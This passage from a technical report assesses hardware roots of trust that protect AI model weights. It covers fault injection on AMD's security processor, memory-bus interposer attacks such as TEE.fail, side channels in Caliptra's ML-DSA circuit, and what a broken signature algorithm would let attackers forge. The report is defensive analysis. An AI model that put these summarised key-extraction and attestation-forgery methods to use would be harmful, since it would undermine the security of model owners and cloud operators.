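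Shen and Qin suggest that future hardware should block writes to the secret fuses. AMD could also derive the keys from the firmware's hash, as DICE does, so that an attacker's firmware would get different keys regardless of its version number. But AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one version number, and newer firmware could no longer produce the keys of older versions.

### Fault injection and side channels

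Roots of trust can also fail without a bug in their code. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip during a security check, for example with a dip in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of light. If the disturbance makes the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature, the chip runs the attacker's firmware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker only observes the chip. Its power use, timing and radiation vary slightly with the data it processes, and after enough observations the attacker may be able to calculate a secret key.

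Robert Buhren and colleagues used fault injection on AMD's security processor in 2021. Shen and Qin report that Buhren's team disturbed the voltage to get past the ROM's signature check, then loaded their own firmware marked as version 255, the highest possible. AMD's chain of hashes gives that version the root seed itself, so the team could extract the secret seeds from three generations of processors, including Milan. The attack usually requires opening the server's case, and AMD's threat model for confidential computing excludes attacks that need physical access.

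CHIPS Alliance cites this attack in the Caliptra specification and warns that an adversary in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time to glitch the chip". Such an adversary could steal a UDS before delivery and still send the undamaged chip to its buyer. CHIPS Alliance therefore gives top priority to countermeasures against extracting secrets without destroying the chip.

| Attack on Caliptra | In the threat model? | Main countermeasure |
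|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the chip | Yes | Keep the most valuable secrets out of reach of all firmware, including Caliptra's own |
| Fault injection | Yes | Sensors that detect abnormal conditions, and protection against them |
| Power and electromagnetic analysis | Yes | Decoy values that obscure the real ones |
| Opening the chip's package | No | Shielded fuses, so that reading them ruins the chip |

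The specification requires countermeasures against glitching and side channels in one passage but only strongly recommends them in another. Two chips with the same Caliptra code may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks.

CHIPS Alliance expects side-channel attacks to be difficult because Caliptra takes up less than a square millimetre of a large chip, and the other circuits produce a lot of noise. This is plausible when the chip is busy, but less so at startup, because Caliptra is one of the first parts to run and derives its most important keys while much of the chip may still be idle.

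Shielded fuses do little to protect a secret that is the same in every chip, because an attacker can buy one chip, destroy it to read the secret, and use the secret against all the others. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to treat any key built into the shared circuit design as having low value, falling to zero within a number of quarters. If a manufacturer builds the key that encrypts the UDS seed into the design, the encryption will delay an attacker but can't replace physical protection of the fuses.

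### Reading keys from memory traffic

Attackers can target a processor's secrets without reaching inside it if those secrets pass through ordinary memory modules. A server CPU encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine, but the ciphertext depends only on the encryption key, the memory address and the data, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces identical ciphertext. Someone watching the memory connection can't read the value directly but can see when it repeats, which is sometimes enough to reconstruct a key.

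Chuang and colleagues exploited this in TEE.fail (The Hacker News, October 2025). They put an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work, and they say hobbyists could build it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

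Researchers attacked a fully patched fifth-generation Intel Xeon machine whose official attestation status was "UpToDate". They extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. With this key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign reports for confidential virtual machines that didn't exist.

Chuang and colleagues also tested AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. The feature can't hide the signals on the memory connection, and they extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine. These were the program's own keys, not the key AMD uses for attestation.

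TEE.fail passed NVIDIA GPU attestation with a report borrowed from another computer, without extracting a key from the GPU. An H100 would be harder to attack with an interposer because its memory is in the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for the device. But that doesn't protect a model whose decryption key is sent to software on the CPU.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes Battering RAM, a related attack from 2025. Its interposer interferes with the traffic instead of only recording it, making several addresses point to the same memory location so that an attacker can access protected data. The attack relies on the same predictable encryption.

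Intel's older design for PCs resisted this kind of attack by mixing in a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped such protections in its server design so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

Intel and AMD treat attacks on the memory connection as out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

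The usual way to restore trust is to update the firmware and derive new keys, but an attacker whose interposer is still in place can extract the new keys too. Intel could revoke a stolen key, but someone would first have to notice the theft, and a device that only reads memory traffic doesn't change any measurement.

This leaves physical security as the main protection. In a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker would need a dishonest employee or a break-in. If an AI developer installs its model on a customer's premises, the customer already has access to the memory slots, and $1,000 is very little compared with the value of the weights.

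## What follows if a signature algorithm is broken

Anyone can read a device's public keys in its certificates or firmware files. Elliptic-curve signatures are safe only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Mathematicians haven't proved that this calculation is hard, but they believe it is because decades of published attempts to find a fast method have failed.

If someone found a way to calculate a private key from its public key, storing a hash of the public key in fuses wouldn't help. The attacker would be signing with the genuine key, so the forged signature would pass every test that a real one passes.

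### Forged firmware and forged reports

An attacker who can forge firmware signatures can make a device run malicious code. Measured boot still records that firmware's hash, so a verifier that doesn't recognise the hash can refuse to send a model's weights.

An attacker who can forge attestation signatures can fake a report without changing any firmware or even having a GPU. They can calculate the manufacturer's root key, use it to certify a key of their own, and sign a report with whatever measurements the verifier expects. They could also add the hash of their own firmware to a file of reference values and forge the file's signature.

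| What the attacker forges | What accepts the forgery | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware signature | The device's ROM | A new chip |
| A device's certificates or report | The verifier | New verifier software, if the device also has a key for another algorithm |
| Reference values or a result token | The verifier or the key server | New software, and new keys at the vendor |

Verifiers are ordinary programs, so their operators can stop accepting a broken algorithm within days. Giving existing devices a new identity is harder. A firmware update might add a better algorithm, but the ROM would still use the old one to certify the updated firmware's key. The owner could instead certify a new key over a direct cable, one machine at a time.

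A broken algorithm is a worse problem for the firmware check, because that check is in ROM and can't be changed for the life of the chip. New firmware can't fix it, since the ROM would still accept an attacker's firmware as well as the vendor's. If the board has a separate root of trust, it could check the firmware first with a different algorithm.

Spare keys help only against a slow attack. Caliptra's firmware file contains the vendor's active elliptic-curve key in full but lists the others only as hashes, so an attacker can't start breaking a spare key until the vendor uses it. Four keys might last a few years if breaking each one takes a year, but the spares are useless if it takes an hour.

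Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify firmware. If the change requires replacing the board, the buyer can still choose another product.

### Two signatures with different mathematics

Caliptra pairs an elliptic-curve signature, ECDSA P-384, with a second signature based on different mathematics. The ROM requires both, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. The second signature is either LMS, which relies only on a hash function, or ML-DSA-87, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, but cryptographers expect LMS and ML-DSA-87 to withstand one.

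| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

Using ML-DSA signatures alongside ECDSA adds little to the size of a firmware image. In the firmware format that CHIPS Alliance publishes, the four signatures, one of each type from both the vendor and the owner, take up 9,446 bytes, compared with 192 for the two ECDSA signatures alone.

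LMS works by repeated hashing. In Caliptra's version, the signer writes the message's hash as 48 digits, each from 0 to 15, and has a secret value for each digit. To sign the digit 9, the signer hashes that digit's secret value 9 times and releases the result. The verifier hashes it another 6 times, making 15 in all, and checks the final value against the public key.

An attacker could hash the released value once more to turn the 9 into a 10. To prevent this, three extra digits hold a checksum that falls when the message digits rise. The attacker would also have to lower a checksum digit, which means running the hash function backwards.

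A signature therefore contains 51 values of 24 bytes each. It also contains 15 hashes of the same length, which link this set of secrets to the public key through a tree, and 36 bytes of other data:

**51 × 24 + 15 × 24 + 36 = 1,620 bytes**

Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature might release enough values for an attacker to forge a third. A tree with 15 levels has 32,768 (2¹⁵) sets. Caliptra allows the vendor 32 trees and the owner one. The signer has to keep track of which sets it has used, even after restoring a signing machine from a backup. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in several security modules in different places.

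A vendor that signs a few releases a year can keep track of which one-time keys it has used. This would be much harder for a chip that signs reports on demand. Caliptra derives the same keys again at every boot, so it would need a permanent record of the one-time keys it had used. Attestation therefore needs an algorithm like ML-DSA, whose keys can sign repeatedly without such a record.

### Which combinations survive

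Caliptra 1.x can require LMS signatures on firmware, and version 1.1 added circuits to speed up checking them. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA for both firmware and certificates. In 2.x chips, a fuse setting selects LMS or ML-DSA as the second firmware signature.

| Caliptra version and setting | Firmware signatures | Attestation signatures | What an attacker can forge after breaking ECDSA | After breaking ML-DSA as well |
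|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, LMS off | ECDSA | ECDSA | Firmware and reports | Firmware and reports |
| 1.x, LMS on | ECDSA and LMS | ECDSA | Reports | Reports |
| 2.x, set to LMS | ECDSA and LMS | ECDSA and ML-DSA | Nothing | Reports |
| 2.x, set to ML-DSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA | Nothing | Firmware and reports |

The attestation results depend on the verifier requiring both signatures. A verifier that checks only the ECDSA certificates gets no benefit from the other certificates.

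Using LMS protects 2.x chips slightly better, because the firmware check and attestation then use different second algorithms. However, everyone who signs firmware with LMS must keep careful records.

No combination in the table remains secure if SHA-384 is broken. Both signatures cover the firmware images only through the images' SHA-384 hashes, so an attacker who could construct a second image with the same hash could reuse the genuine signatures.

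Buyers should ask the manufacturer how it set the fuses. The Caliptra specification describes LMS and ML-DSA as options, and a note above its fuse table says the table needs updating for version 2.0. The ROM measures whether LMS checking is on, so a verifier can also check that setting.

### Adams Bridge and its side channels

Caliptra creates and checks ML-DSA signatures in a dedicated circuit called Adams Bridge. According to CHIPS Alliance, the circuit supports only ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, because CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms for classified systems, allows no other version. The Adams Bridge release in Caliptra 2.1 also handles ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys.

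The central step in an ML-DSA signature is roughly:

**z = y + c × s**

Here s is the secret key, c is a value that depends on the message, and y is a fresh random value that hides the secret in the result. The signature includes z, and anyone can compute c. Because s stays the same from one signature to the next, an attacker can combine measurements of the chip's power use over thousands of signatures. The attacker guesses a small piece of s, predicts how the power use should vary across those signatures, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements.

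*Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* (2025), by Merve Karabulut of Florida Atlantic University (not Microsoft's Emre Karabulut) and Azarderakhsh, reported the first such attack on Adams Bridge. The attack targeted the modular reduction after the multiplication, where the circuit takes a remainder to keep the numbers small. It recovered the secret key from about 10,000 power measurements.

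The attack targeted the October 2024 release running on a programmable test chip, which is easier to measure than a small block inside a busy GPU. But *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a separate review of the published design, in which Saarinen found that it didn't mask the secret key as a full defence requires. Masking splits the key into shares that each look random on their own.

*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) finds that Adams Bridge masks only part of the calculation. In one of the main steps of ML-DSA, the circuit masks the first of eight layers, then recombines the shares and protects the other seven by shuffling the order of operations, with an effective 64 orders per layer. Shuffling makes the leaked signal harder to read but does not remove it. Adams Bridge's designers report that tests with up to a million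 measurements found no simple leakage in the critical data paths, so the newer design may well be harder to attack than the one Karabulut and Azarderakhsh tested.

lowRISC's *A side-channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a more thorough implementation that masks the whole algorithm against the simplest class of power analysis.

None of these leaks helps an attacker forge firmware, because the firmware check uses only public keys. They could expose the chip's own attestation key to an attacker with physical access, who would still have to forge the ECDSA signature. If ECDSA were also broken, a key leaked from one chip could be enough to pass attestation, because a verifier that accepts any genuine chip would accept an impostor using that chip's keys.

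### Devices that use P-384 alone

NVIDIA lists ECDSA P-384 as the only algorithm for signing measurements from the external roots of trust and the TPM in the GB200 rack's switch tray, so the tray's reports have no second signature to rely on if ECDSA is broken. The list covers attestation, not firmware signing. On the H100, the firmware supplied with the driver comes with a 3,072-bit RSA key, and RSA, like ECDSA, is vulnerable to a large quantum computer.

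The tray's roots of trust use SPDM 1.1. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, version 1.4 was the first with post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange. DMTF published it in May 2025, and it supports ML-DSA, ML-KEM and another signature scheme, SLH-DSA. *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the March 2026 revision of the TPM standard added ML-DSA and ML-KEM.

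To use the new standards, each existing device needs firmware that supports them, a post-quantum key and a certificate for that key. In slides from a 2024 workshop, DMTF urged manufacturers to build the algorithms into silicon and warned that I2C, a slow serial bus common in server management, is insufficient for post-quantum cryptography.

The warning reflects how long large keys and signatures take to send. With ML-DSA-87, the key and signature in one certificate take up 7,219 bytes, so a chain of five certificates needs at least 36,095. Sending that much data takes nearly three seconds at I2C's basic speed of 100,000 bits per second. The keys and signatures in an ECDSA P-384 chain of the same length take less than a tenth of a second.

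### The December 2026 announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics but doesn't name the algorithms. It also says the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, and Constantin (2026) reported no change on 6 December in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

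Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had said in a statement that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA separately advised operators of classified systems to speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and still accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for root certificates. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that P-384 might work as a stopgap. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits.

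Other clues are second-hand. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and all elliptic curves are affected. The public evidence doesn't establish whether P-384 is broken.

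A partial weakness could affect P-256 and P-384 very differently. The best published attacks need about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256 and 2¹⁹² for P-384. Suppose a new method cut both exponents by a third. P-256 would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps, which is dangerously low, while P-384 would take 2¹²⁸, the minimum that Caliptra's threat model accepts. A slightly better method would put P-384 below that minimum.

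The announcement strengthens the case for adding a second signature and for keeping the first, whichever algorithms it concerns. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is a different scheme, but it is also young, and a chip that also checks ECDSA doesn't have to rely on ML-DSA alone.

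Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and NIST (2026) has urged other organisations to speed up their migrations too. Organisations can replace software and certificates on that schedule, but not the ROM in an accelerator that is already running. For a chip whose ROM checks only ECDSA or RSA, the options are to restrict who can send it firmware, add another check before firmware reaches it, or retire it early.

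An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it after breaking the key exchange. If a developer sends model weights, or the key to them, to the server over a connection whose key exchange uses only elliptic curves, an attacker could therefore obtain the weights later, even if every attestation was genuine at the time. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only once someone can make one. For this reason, Valsorda and Hurst both recommend upgrading key exchange first, using ML-KEM alongside an existing method.
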